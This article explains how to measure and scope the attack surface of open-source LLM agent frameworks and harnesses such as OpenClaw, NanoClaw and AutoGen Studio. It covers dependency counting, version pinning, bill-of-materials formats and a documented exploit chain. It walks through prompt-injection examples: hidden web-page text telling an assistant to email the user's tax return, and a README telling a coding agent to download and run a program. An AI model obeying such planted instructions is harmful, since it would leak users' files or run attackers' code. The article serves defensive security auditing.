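# Measuring the attack surface of open-source LLM agent frameworks

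## What an attack surface is and what an LLM agent adds to it

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points through which an attacker can send data into the system, take data out of it or make it act. On a web server, those points include the login form, the open network ports and the administrator's account. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, carries out a task by choosing and calling software functions, such as those that read files or send email. Many developers build agents on open-source software libraries called frameworks, such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Every function, access right and installed package in an agent can add to its attack surface. An auditor measures that surface by listing and counting these items for one exact installation, so that a security team can compare two versions or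 decide what to switch off.

### Surface, vulnerability, threat, risk and exposure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. Other examples in a paper on *attack surface definitions* range from a list of features, such as open network sockets, to all code and interfaces available to users.

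NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Besides coding mistakes, the causes can include configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, according to the *Vulnerability* page of CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. A threat, in the narrow sense that suits an audit, is someone with the intent and the means to exploit a vulnerability. NIST's *threat* entry is wider and covers any circumstance or event that could do harm, while intent appears under its *threat source* entry. NIST's *risk* entry treats risk as a function of likelihood and harm.

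If a web server lets visitors upload photographs, the upload form is part of its attack surface even if nothing is wrong with the form. If an attacker can make the server run an uploaded file as a program, that is a vulnerability. A thief who wants the customer list is a threat, and the risk depends on how likely the theft is and how much harm it would do. Fixing the bug doesn't change the attack surface, but removing the form shrinks it and also stops attackers from using the form to exploit bugs nobody has found yet.

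Exposure is what an attacker could reach or do if an attack succeeded. It implies neither malice nor a known flaw. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured exposure and malice separately in 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Seven in ten skills had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reaching the network. About one in twenty received a threat verdict, meaning that its score for malicious intent passed a fixed threshold. A language model inferred the capabilities from each skill's files, and the sample left out both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so these shares are not rates for the marketplaces as a whole. Still, the gap between the two shares is so wide that it would remain even with a fair amount of error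 in either figure. Pandey and colleagues use "risk" to mean the severity of exposure alone, whereas NIST's glossary also includes likelihood.

### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) proposes a way to judge whether a new release of Windows is more secure than the last by counting attack opportunities. These are features more likely than others to attract an attack, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in them. The paper lists 20 kinds for Windows, including open sockets, services that start by default, enabled guest accounts and files over which every user has full control. The researchers rejected the two usual measures, counts of bugs and counts of security bulletins. A bug count omits undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. A bulletin count does not account for configuration,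 such as whether a feature was on by default or ran with administrator rights. Howard's formula weights the attack opportunities and adds them into one score, but the researchers trusted the count for each kind more than the total. They also warned against using the score to compare Windows with Linux, because the relevant features and the threats differ.

Their approach depends on looking at what is actually running. Windows 2000 turned on Microsoft's web server by default, and many people hit by the Code Red and Nimda worms, including one of the paper's authors, didn't know they were running it.

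The objection to bug counts also applies to agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports over 100 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, and a project that popular attracts people who look for bugs. An obscure agent with no reported vulnerabilities may be safer, or nobody may have looked for bugs in it.

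### One turn of an agent

Pirch and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the agent offers to the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness, the program that runs the agent, does everything else. It gives the model its context, executes its tool calls and enforces permissions. Some papers call the harness the runtime or the host.

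Their running example is a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. One turn goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It includes standing instructions, the user's request, stored facts such as the user's location, and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Here that might be the weather service and the name of a town.
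3. The harness parses this text and runs the tool, usually with the rights of the person who started the agent.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The next output might be a call to the spreadsheet tool.

The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) gives the same loop in symbols. Let τ be the interaction history and ρ the stored material (memory, installed skills and tool specifications). The harness builds the context *c* = φ(τ, ρ), the model generates an output *y* from *c*, and the harness turns that output into an action *a* = ψ(*y*, τ, ρ). Anyone who can write into τ or ρ can therefore influence *y*. The function ψ is the last place inside the agent where ordinary code can block the action.

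Frameworks supply ready-made parts for this loop. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI as offering reusable code for calling tools, keeping memory and coordinating several agents. A developer uses those parts to build an agent, whereas a product like OpenClaw comes with its harness already built.

Tools can also come from outside the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol for connecting LLM applications to external tools and data (*HarnessSecurity-Bench*, 2026). The server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model uses those descriptions to choose among them. A malicious server can therefore describe a harmless tool but implement a harmful one (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Servers on the user's machine typically run as separate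 processes with all of the user's file permissions. According to *My Credentials, Please* (2026), the tool-approval prompt does not restrict which files those processes can open. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all harnesses enable newly added tools while they run, so if a remote server adds a tool for deleting code repositories, the agent gains it without anyone's approval.

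The model reads a skill's instructions, and the model's output determines which tools run. The harness generally cannot execute a skill as it can a tool. Pirch and colleagues observe that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. Some skills also include their own scripts.

Frameworks, tools and servers depend on packages, which are bundles of published code. Packages often depend on further packages. Their code normally runs with the permissions of the program that loads them, even if the model never calls a tool.

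### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the weather agent can also read the user's files and send email, and that it takes the forecast from a web page. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to email the user's tax return to a certain address. The harness copies the page's text into the context, as it does with every tool result. The model receives the hidden instruction along with the user's request, and it may respond by calling the email tool. Because the call is well formed and the tool is permitted, the harness sends the file. The attacker didn't need an account on the user's computer or a bug in the email tool.

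Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no direct access to the system plants text that the model then treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour their own instructions or by marking outside text as data. Blocking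 known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword the request. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

The weather agent in this example is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to state which one it was using. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and carries the right to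 write to it. The user could then have passed on only rights they already had.

David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed this way, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to use ordinary, non-LLM code to limit what the system can do, and to assume that the worst case of an injection is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. This assumption is useful for measuring exposure because an auditor can list the tools.

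### What changes in the counting

Howard and colleagues could count the open sockets on a Windows machine. An agent that browses the web can take in text from any public page, and one that reads email can take it from anyone who knows the address. Nobody can count all those texts, though an auditor can count the channels that carry them into the context. That total depends heavily on how one groups the channels. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* sorts the attack surfaces of coding agents into six kinds, *Risky-Bench* (2026) uses five for agents that help with everyday tasks, and *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists ten. Comparing totals from different papers therefore reveals very little about which agent is safer. Memory is a further complication because an injected line that the agent saves can affect later sessions in which nobody opens the original page.

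The route from entry to effect is also harder to trace in an LLM agent. In an ordinary program, the route is in the code, where an analyst can follow it by hand or with a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant with web access and a shell tool, which runs operating-system commands. A user asks the assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up, but an attacker has added an instruction to the project's README file for the AI to download and run a program. The model's output, rather than code written by a programmer, creates the path from the README file to the download at run time, and might not do so if the context were slightly different.

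Dehghantanha cautiously assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Pirch and colleagues likewise treat the model as completely untrusted. On that assumption, every channel for outside text connects to every action the agent can take, so an agent with 4 such channels and 10 actions has 40 possible routes. An email tool that both reads and sends adds one channel and one action, which raises the total to 5 × 11 = 55. In this sense, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is right that the surface grows with the product of the additions rather than their sum. The product is an upper limit, because a harness may block some combinations or ask the user first, and the model may ignore the injected instruction.

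The resources an attack can reach are easier to list than the ways it can enter, because a given installation has a finite set of tools, permission grants and packages. The number of each describes this part of the attack surface.

- Actions: what could an attacker who controls the model's output make the agent do? A reachable action is an operation with an outside effect that the model can cause in a stated configuration. For the weather agent, sending an email is one.
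- Permissions: how far do those actions extend? A permission is a grant that lets a tool or agent perform a class of operations. It matters a good deal whether the email tool can write to any address or only to the user's own.
- Dependencies: whose code does the agent rely on? For the weather agent the answer includes the spreadsheet package and every package that it pulls in.

The dependency count is included because some attacks need no injection. For example, one attacker in Dehghantanha's survey publishes a malicious package or plugin and waits for someone to install it. Permissions need their own count because the number of tools can be a misleading measure of exposure. An attacker who gains control of an agent whose only tool is an unrestricted shell can do almost anything the agent's user can, while thirty narrow tools, each confined to a single folder, may expose far less.

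## Choosing which agent and which configuration to measure

An auditor has to decide what to measure before counting anything. A report on "LangChain" could cover the downloadable package, a weather agent built with it, or that same agent running on an office computer with access to the company's email. These have different actions, permissions and dependencies, so a count for one can mislead someone assessing another.

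### Library, assembled agent or deployed agent

To measure a framework as a library, the auditor counts the packages it installs, the tools it ships and the permissions those tools have by default. The result can help a team choose between two frameworks or decide whether to upgrade. It doesn't show what an attacker could do to a particular agent, because a library does nothing until a developer connects a model and picks the tools. A framework can also look small because it leaves more for the developer to add. If it has no web scraper, anyone who needs one must install another package, which the count omits.

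An assembled agent has a harness, a model, standing instructions and a chosen set of tools, but only test accounts. The auditor can list every action the model can cause and try attacks without risking anyone's data. Developers can use the list to compare two releases or to decide which tools to include. The list doesn't show how much harm an attack would do, since an email tool connected to an empty test mailbox looks the same there as one connected to the finance director's.

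The owner of a deployed agent, which has real accounts and data, needs to measure that installation to decide, for example, whether to take away the email tool. The result applies only to that installation and goes out of date when somebody adds a skill or grants a new permission. The measurement should also cover the software around the agent. NanoClaw is an open-source assistant that runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Its maintainers say that vulnerability scanners find hundreds to thousands of known flaws in OpenClaw, in an agent called Hermes, and in NanoClaw itself without extra hardening. The Chromium browser accounts for a steady share of them. The maintainers were announcing a hardened version, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Still, anyone who counts only the packages named in an agent's source code could easily miss a web browser.

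### Agents that use no general framework

Results from the best-known frameworks mostly don't carry over to popular coding agents. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and OpenClaw. In roughly four million lines, they found that the developers had written their own loops and that no harness imports LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen or any of a dozen other general-purpose frameworks. Even Gemini CLI doesn't use Google's own framework.

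An audit of LangChain therefore does not measure the exposure of these eleven systems. For a product like Claude Code, the auditor should target the harness and measure it as an assembled or deployed agent.

The finding doesn't extend to agents in general. Barbaste and colleagues chose the systems for variety rather than at random, and almost all are coding agents. OpenClaw is included as a contrast because it passes coding work to other agents. A company's in-house customer-service agent may well run on LangChain. The distinction between frameworks and harnesses is also becoming less clear, since LangChain now ships its own harness, Deep Agents, built on LangGraph. It therefore helps to check what an agent imports before choosing a target.

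### Default, maximal and actual configurations

The default configuration is what people get if they install the software and change nothing. It is the fairest basis for judging a vendor's choices, and it matters because many users never look at the settings, as Howard and colleagues found with the web server in Windows 2000. Cohen (2026) makes the same complaint about OpenClaw in *Don't trust AI agents*. OpenClaw can run agents in a Docker container, but this sandbox is off by default, and Cohen says most users never turn it on. He gives no usage data, and he created NanoClaw as a rival to OpenClaw. The comparison table by Barbaste and colleagues lists OpenClaw's sandbox as "None", which fits Cohen's account of the default but could lead readers to conclude that OpenClaw has no optional sandbox either.

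The maximal configuration, with everything enabled, gives an upper limit on the attack surface, which is useful to a security team that can't control what its users switch on. Because users can add any MCP server or skill they like, the auditor has to decide what to include. A workable rule is to turn on every tool and integration that ships with the chosen version and turn off every optional protection, since the result would not be an upper limit with protections on.

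This rule can be hard to apply fairly to NanoClaw, which ships a small core. Users add Telegram or Slack by having a coding agent merge the code into their own copy. OpenClaw ships with many more integrations. Comparing the two as installed would credit NanoClaw for lacking features that its users may add soon afterward. It would be better to give both agents the same messaging channels and tools before measuring them.

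The actual configuration is the one in use on a particular machine. The auditor has to read it from the running installation, since the documentation only describes the possible settings. For a deployed agent, this is usually the right configuration to measure, and comparing it with the defaults will show the owner what they have added.

Cohen objects that switching features off doesn't help much in a large program, because the code for unused integrations is still loaded, still part of the attack surface and still reachable by prompt injection. He has a point about dependencies, since packages run even if the model never calls them. But the claim is too strong for actions. If the harness doesn't offer the model a Discord tool and holds no Discord account, an injected instruction can't make it post there by the normal route. The code may not be present either, as OpenClaw's *Dependency locking*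 page describes plugins, including one for Discord, as separately published packages. An auditor should therefore count all installed packages but only enabled actions.

The model is also part of the configuration. A count that assumes the model will obey any injected instruction is the same for every model, but the results of real attacks vary by model. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 tests in which planted content survives in memory, a skill or a shared file and affects a later, innocent request. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the attack stops earlier. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the model, Claude Code scored 39.4 and Codex CLI scored 62.3. Claude Code's score ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model. An auditor who plans to check the counts against real attacks should name both the harness and the model.

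### Who the attacker is

An agent's attack surface can be much larger for one attacker than for another, so the scope should state what the attacker can do at the start.

For an agent that reads outside material, the obvious attacker is someone who can write text that reaches the model. Cohen treats even the members of a user's group chats as untrusted, since any of them could send a prompt injection. To measure exposure to this attacker, the auditor counts the channels that carry outside text, the actions the model can cause, and the permissions those actions use.

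Other attackers can reach a network port on which the agent accepts connections. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* about agents exposed without strong authentication. Anyone who connects to such an agent can give it orders directly instead of hiding them in a web page. The relevant counts are the open ports and the operations available through each one before and after login. If the agent accepts connections only from its own computer, a remote attacker cannot reach its ports.

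An attacker may also publish a package that the agent's owner installs. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Shadanai/Openclaw package* (2026) describes a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, that used OpenClaw's name. Several versions contained a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. GitLab links it to the attack of 31 March 2026 on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. Removing tools from the agent won't stop this kind of malware, so the auditor has to check the dependencies and where they come from.

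Li and colleagues also include the danger that an agent may misread a vague request and delete the wrong files, with no attacker involved. The list of actions and permissions helps judge this risk too, but the risk is a question of reliability, and auditors should state whether they cover it.

### The published sizes of OpenClaw and NanoClaw

Comparisons of OpenClaw and NanoClaw give inconsistent figures because writers don't state the scope of their counts. They have reported 45, 70 or "hundreds" of dependencies for OpenClaw, and from 500 to more than 29,000 lines of code for NanoClaw.

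Most of the dependency figures trace back to the NanoClaw project. *500 Lines vs. 50 Modules* (2026), published two days after NanoClaw's release on 31 January, gives OpenClaw "45+ dependencies" and 8 configuration files. dsebastien's notes, *NanoClaw*, reproduce a project description with the same numbers. By 28 February, Cohen put the figures at over 70 dependencies and 53 configuration files. The rise from 8 configuration files to 53 looks more like a change in what the project counted than growth in OpenClaw, though OpenClaw may also have grown that month.

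The word "hundreds" comes from VentureBeat's account of what Cohen found when he first looked at OpenClaw. The article gives no counting rule. It discloses that Cohen's public relations firm often works with companies the outlet covers.

The difference between 70 and hundreds very probably arises because the smaller figure counts only direct dependencies and the larger one includes transitive dependencies. The comparison table on NanoClaw's website now labels the 70 as "direct runtime dependencies", and the package index DepScope also lists tens of direct dependencies for OpenClaw. Fedora, a Linux distribution, provides independent evidence for the larger figure. Rix (2026), in *Review Request*, proposed OpenClaw 2026.5.4 for inclusion, and the Fedora reviewer found that it bundled about 200 or more packages. More than 30 of them belong to Amazon's software kit for its cloud services, which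 shows how a few direct dependencies can bring in many others. Both figures can be right, but OpenClaw's "hundreds" and NanoClaw's 12 direct dependencies measure different things.

Even "all of OpenClaw's dependencies" is ambiguous. According to the *Dependency locking* page, the source code has a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. The published program doesn't include one and finds its packages at installation. Two people who install the same release a month apart may therefore get different packages, which is one reason to pin versions.

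The differences in NanoClaw's reported line count are harder to explain. VentureBeat gives roughly 500 lines for the "core logic", while *NanoClaw vs OpenClaw* (Chen, 2026) cites the project's website for about 3,900 lines in the entire project. *500 Lines vs. 50 Modules* gives 500 lines for "the whole thing". On 21 February, *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quoted Karpathy, an AI researcher, as putting the "core engine" at about 4,000 lines. A week later, Cohen gave about 3,000 for the codebase. Because writers use "core" for both the smallest and largest figures, the distinction between core and whole project doesn't explain the differences. The project was also changing quickly, so growth can't be separated from changes in counting method without knowing the exact version behind each figure.

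The table on NanoClaw's site now lists NanoClaw at about 29,300 lines in 200 files. It still lists OpenClaw at 434,453 lines in 3,680 files, the same figures Chen copied in March, so the site has apparently updated only NanoClaw's column. By these figures, OpenClaw had about 111 times as many lines as NanoClaw in March and has about 15 times as many now.

At every date, the comparison also leaves out the harness code that each product relies on, which is a more serious omission. NanoClaw runs on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, "which means you're running Claude Code directly", according to an archived copy of the project's introduction. Barbaste and colleagues put Claude Code in the class of 500,000 lines or more. Even if Cohen is right that a competent developer can read NanoClaw in an afternoon, that reading doesn't cover the harness that executes the tool calls. OpenClaw relies on code from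 Pi, a coding agent of roughly 80,000 to 110,000 lines, and Fedora's list includes four Pi packages. An auditor who wants to know how much code can touch the user's files has to count these layers for both products.

None of this weakens Cohen's better argument for NanoClaw, that each agent runs in its own container and can access only the folders the user has shared with it. A line count can't measure that difference in permissions.

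### The AgentForge comparison

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents*, compare frameworks as libraries. Their table covers nine, including these six:

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | over 100,000 | 50+ |
| AutoGen | about 40,000 | 40+ |
| LangGraph | about 20,000 | 15+ |
| CrewAI | about 15,000 | 20+ |
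| smolagents | about 8,000 | 12 |
| AgentForge | about 5,000 | 10 |

The researchers counted lines of code by running a program called cloc on the core source code, leaving out tests, examples and documentation. They give no rule for counting dependencies, so a reader can't tell whether "50+" includes transitive or optional packages. The table also has no version numbers. LangGraph's entry is puzzling because the researchers describe LangGraph as an extension of LangChain that inherits its complexity, yet they list far fewer dependencies for it. The count of 15 may leave out packages that are installed with LangChain.

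Jafari and colleagues built AgentForge, the smallest framework in the table, and present its small size as an advantage. Their interest in the result is not evidence that they miscounted. The twentyfold gap in code size between LangChain and AgentForge would probably remain under a different counting rule, but the gap between AgentForge's 10 dependencies and smolagents' 12 might not.

A short program does not necessarily have a small attack surface. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has a single tool, but that tool runs shell commands. Their paper describes it as roughly 100 lines long and also places it in a size class of about 5,000 lines. They warn that their line counts only indicate orders of magnitude and that other counting conventions would give different figures.

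### A scope statement

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by filling in a short form before starting and publishing it with the results. The entries below are for an imaginary deployment of the weather agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision to support | Whether the agent should keep its email tool |
| Target | Deployed agent, with its name and exact version |
| Harness and model | Name and version of each, including any harness underneath |
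| Configuration | Settings in use on the audit date; sandbox off; no approval needed for email |
| Tools and extensions | Weather, spreadsheet, file and email tools; one MCP server; no skills |
| Accounts and data | One employee's mailbox and documents folder |
| Attackers included | Anyone who can edit a web page the agent reads, send it email or publish a package it installs |
| Attackers left out | Anyone on the network, because the agent accepts no outside connections |
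| Dependency rule | Direct and transitive packages as installed, with separate totals; operating system packages left out |
| Code size | Not reported |

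## Pinning versions so that an audit can be repeated

The scope statement must include the exact version of the target, but a release number often isn't exact enough. For an audit to be repeatable, a second auditor must be able to install the same software with the same settings and get the same lists. Auditors make this possible by pinning each component, which means specifying one exact version of it by version number, commit or cryptographic hash. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.

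### What each kind of pin fixes

A release number, such as 0.4.2.2 for the AutoGen Studio package, identifies one published version of one package. It doesn't fix the versions of that package's dependencies, which publishers often give as ranges ("2.0 or later"). A release can also include separate files for Windows, macOS and Linux.

A commit is a saved state of a source code repository, and its hash identifies the contents of every file in it. Auditors need to record the commit for agents that people run from source, such as NanoClaw. NanoClaw's users merge new features into their own copies, so auditors need the commit from the user's copy. Building a program usually downloads packages from elsewhere, and a commit fixes their versions only if the repository contains a lockfile and the build uses it.

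A lockfile usually records a version and a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. An installer that enforces the hashes will reject a file that doesn't match. The lockfile has no effect if the installer doesn't read it, as when someone installs the published version of OpenClaw. It also doesn't cover the operating system, and it may not cover things the agent downloads later, such as a web browser.

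A container image is a packaged file system from which a container starts. Its digest, a hash of the image, fixes the operating system packages, the agent and all the agent's packages. It doesn't fix the settings, passwords and folders that the user supplies when the container starts. One digest can also refer to a set of images for different types of processor, so the record should name the processor type.

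The digest pins the most, but comparing two digests shows only that something has changed. The lockfile is worth keeping too, because comparing two lockfiles shows which packages changed.

### Why "latest" gives two auditors different software

A tag is a readable label, such as "latest" or "v2", that the publisher can move to a newer image or commit at any time. A command that doesn't specify a package version can also fetch different code from one day to the next. Suppose the weather agent starts its spreadsheet server with `npx -y @example/sheets`, which fetches a package from npm and runs it. On Monday an auditor gets version 1.4 and lists three tools. On Tuesday the publisher releases version 1.5, which adds a tool for deleting spreadsheets. On Wednesday a second auditor follows the same instructions and lists four tools. Both lists are correct, even though the agent's configuration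 file hasn't changed.

A third auditor might get version 1.3, because npm can reuse a copy already on the machine. Docker also reuses an existing container image by default. So even two audits on the same afternoon can cover different software.

Unpinned MCP servers are common in public agent configurations. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 GitHub repositories, each containing a setup with at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP server declarations. In 260 of them, at least one declaration named an MCP package without a version. That is 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration, or 9.8% of all setups.

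The researchers' scanner flagged 272 repositories for unpinned packages. A second program downloaded each one at the same commit, applied the same rule and reproduced all 961 findings. The researchers dropped 12 repositories in which the declaration was, for example, part of a test or a template. A language model labeled the disputed cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Across all the rules in the study, the reviewer agreed with 93.3% of the labels, but with only 70.7% of the model's. This weaker agreement hardly matters for unpinned packages, because counting all 272 flagged repositories would raise the share of repositories with them only to 25.6%.

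The other three quarters of the setups may not have pinned everything. Some may use only remote servers, which have no local package to pin, and the study didn't look at transitive dependencies. The repositories came from GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which over-represent people who advertise their agent tools, so private company setups could be better or worse.

### What else the record needs

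Pinned software can still behave differently under different settings, which a lockfile doesn't capture, so the record also needs a copy of the configuration with the passwords removed. Kapner and colleagues found that 67 of the 2,660 setups approved in advance either unrestricted shell commands or broad use of a program that can run other code, such as Python.

An audit has to record the harness version along with the settings, because the same settings file can grant different permissions under different versions. For example, Claude Code has a mode called bypassPermissions, which skips approval prompts. Since version 2.1.257, a project's own settings file can no longer turn it on. An auditor who has the file but not the version can't tell whether the agent would have prompted for approval before acting.

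An audit also needs to pin the scanner's commit. All the scan records in *Scanning the Harness* give the scanner's version as 7.15.0, yet 2,861 of them came from one commit and 310 from another. The scanner's rules also wrongly treated permission to run `find`, a file-search program, as permission to run any command, because `find` can start other programs. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use of `find`. A second program that checked the findings had the same error, so it confirmed the wrong ones, and the researchers removed 62 of them after reading the documentation. Without the scanner's commit, a later reader can't tell whether a count comes from before or after a correction like this one.

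A count of known vulnerabilities should also include the date of the vulnerability database used. The database keeps growing, so scanning the same OpenClaw files a few months apart could give very different totals.

The record should give the model's full identifier, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. It should also include any model that helped with the audit itself. The saved judgements in *Scanning the Harness* came from Claude Fable 5.1, but the script now uses a different model by default, so rerunning it without checking the model would not repeat the original procedure.

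Finally, the auditor should note the operating system, the account the agent runs under and any other services on the machine. The AutoGen Studio case below depends on those other services.

### AgentRiskBOM as a format for the record

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages in a program. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a similar document for agents. It links to an existing SBOM for the packages and adds fields for what the agent can access and do. The fields fall into ten groups:

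| Group | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment |
| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting |
| Prompts and policy | Hashes of the prompts, trusted sources of input |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects |
| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data |
| Orchestration | Framework, step limit, network access, sandbox |
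| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, approval rules, emergency stop |
| Links between agents | Delegation, shared memory |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals |
| Provenance | Commit hash, time, signature, links to other bills of materials |

Whoever fills in the document can mark a field as unknown or not applicable. This is useful because a company may refuse to publish its prompts but agree to publish their hashes, which still show whether a prompt has changed.

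Dutta and Moharir filled in the document for 13 open-source agents and frameworks, including OpenHands, CrewAI and AutoGen, and all 13 fitted the format. They then made 33 changes to the documents, such as adding a tool, removing an approval rule or switching off logging. A comparison program found every change and classified it correctly. This was an easy test, because every change was to a field the program was designed to compare. It shows that the comparison works when the document is accurate. The program can't detect a tool that an owner adds but forgets to declare, and the researchers acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

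They also report that AgentRiskBOM covers 14 of 16 capabilities, against 1 for an SBOM. Most of the 16 are features of agents, such as approval rules and autonomy level, so an ordinary package list was unlikely to score well. The comparison fairly describes what an SBOM leaves out, but it doesn't show that AgentRiskBOM is complete. For instance, its published field list has no entry for the vulnerability database, so an auditor would have to add the database's date.

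The format includes a risk score out of 100. A second formula ranked the same agents in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be identical), but the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. For repeated audits, the list of changed fields is much more useful than the score.

### The AutoGen Studio builds

AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on it, called AutoJack, that affects only some builds.

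The attack needs a computer that runs both AutoGen Studio and an agent with a web browser. The agent opens a page that the attacker controls, and code in that page connects to AutoGen Studio's MCP route, the local address through which the program starts MCP servers. Three weaknesses then combine:

1. The route trusted connections from the same computer. That rule keeps out a hostile page in an ordinary user's browser, but the researchers found that a page in the agent's browser could pass the check.
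2. The login check skipped the MCP route, because its programmers expected the route to do its own checking, and it didn't.
3. The route ran whatever command the request contained, without checking that the command would start an MCP server.

The attacker could therefore run any program with the rights of the account running AutoGen Studio. The researchers demonstrated this by opening the Windows calculator. They reported no attacks in the wild.

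Whether an installation was open to this attack depended on the build:

| Build | Vulnerable MCP route | Who had it in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4.2.2, the stable release | No | Anyone who ran a plain `pip install` |
| 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, pre-releases | Yes | Anyone who asked for pre-releases or pinned one |
| Source code after the route was added and before commit b047730 | Yes | Anyone who built from the repository in that period |
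| Source code from commit b047730 onward | No, fixed | Anyone who built from the repository later |

The fix, dated 11 March 2026, stores the command on the server in advance instead of reading it from the request, and puts the MCP route behind the normal login check. In June, no package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, contained the fix. The stable release was safe because it had never included the route.

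Published accounts differ on whether the vulnerable code reached PyPI. Microsoft wrote that it never appeared in a PyPI release. Its researchers had downloaded 0.4.2.2 and searched all 55 Python files without finding the route. The Hacker News (2026) also downloaded the two pre-releases and found the route in both. Neither had been withdrawn, so anyone could install them from PyPI. Microsoft's finding about 0.4.2.2 stands, but its statement about PyPI releases in general is too broad.

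Microsoft's article also contradicts itself. It quotes login code that skips the address `/api/mcp` and attributes that code to the version on PyPI, but later reports that a search of 0.4.2.2 found no mention of `/api/mcp`. The quoted code may have come from a pre-release or from the repository. A file hash beside the quotation would have shown which files it came from.

An audit report from June that named its target only as "AutoGen Studio, latest version" could have referred to the stable package without the route, the newest pre-release with it, or the repository with the fix. Microsoft warns that standard software inventories can miss packages installed with pip, so the auditor has to look at the installed files.

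### What a pin cannot fix

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so an auditor has no file to hash. The provider may change the model without changing its name. Dated model names reduce this problem while the provider keeps the dated version available, but the auditor still has to trust the provider about which version is running.

Remote tool servers have the same problem. An auditor can save a dated copy of the server's list of tools and their descriptions, and compare it with the list at the next audit. This will reveal a new tool, but not a change to the code of a tool whose description stays the same. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that permissions granted to a tool could persist after its code changed in all seven agent frameworks it evaluated. For a tool installed locally, the record should therefore include hashes of both the code and the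 description.

An agent may act differently from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, because the model chooses each token partly at random. Setting a seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, is supposed to make them repeatable, but not every agent lets the auditor set one. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source agents and frameworks on a set of attacks and harmless tasks. The researchers froze each one by commit and image digest, fixed the prompts and test files, and used the same model at a low temperature of 0.1. They could pass a seed to the model only in LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, while TaskWeaver, Agent Zero and Goose offered no equivalent guarantee. They ran every applicable combination of task and target three times.

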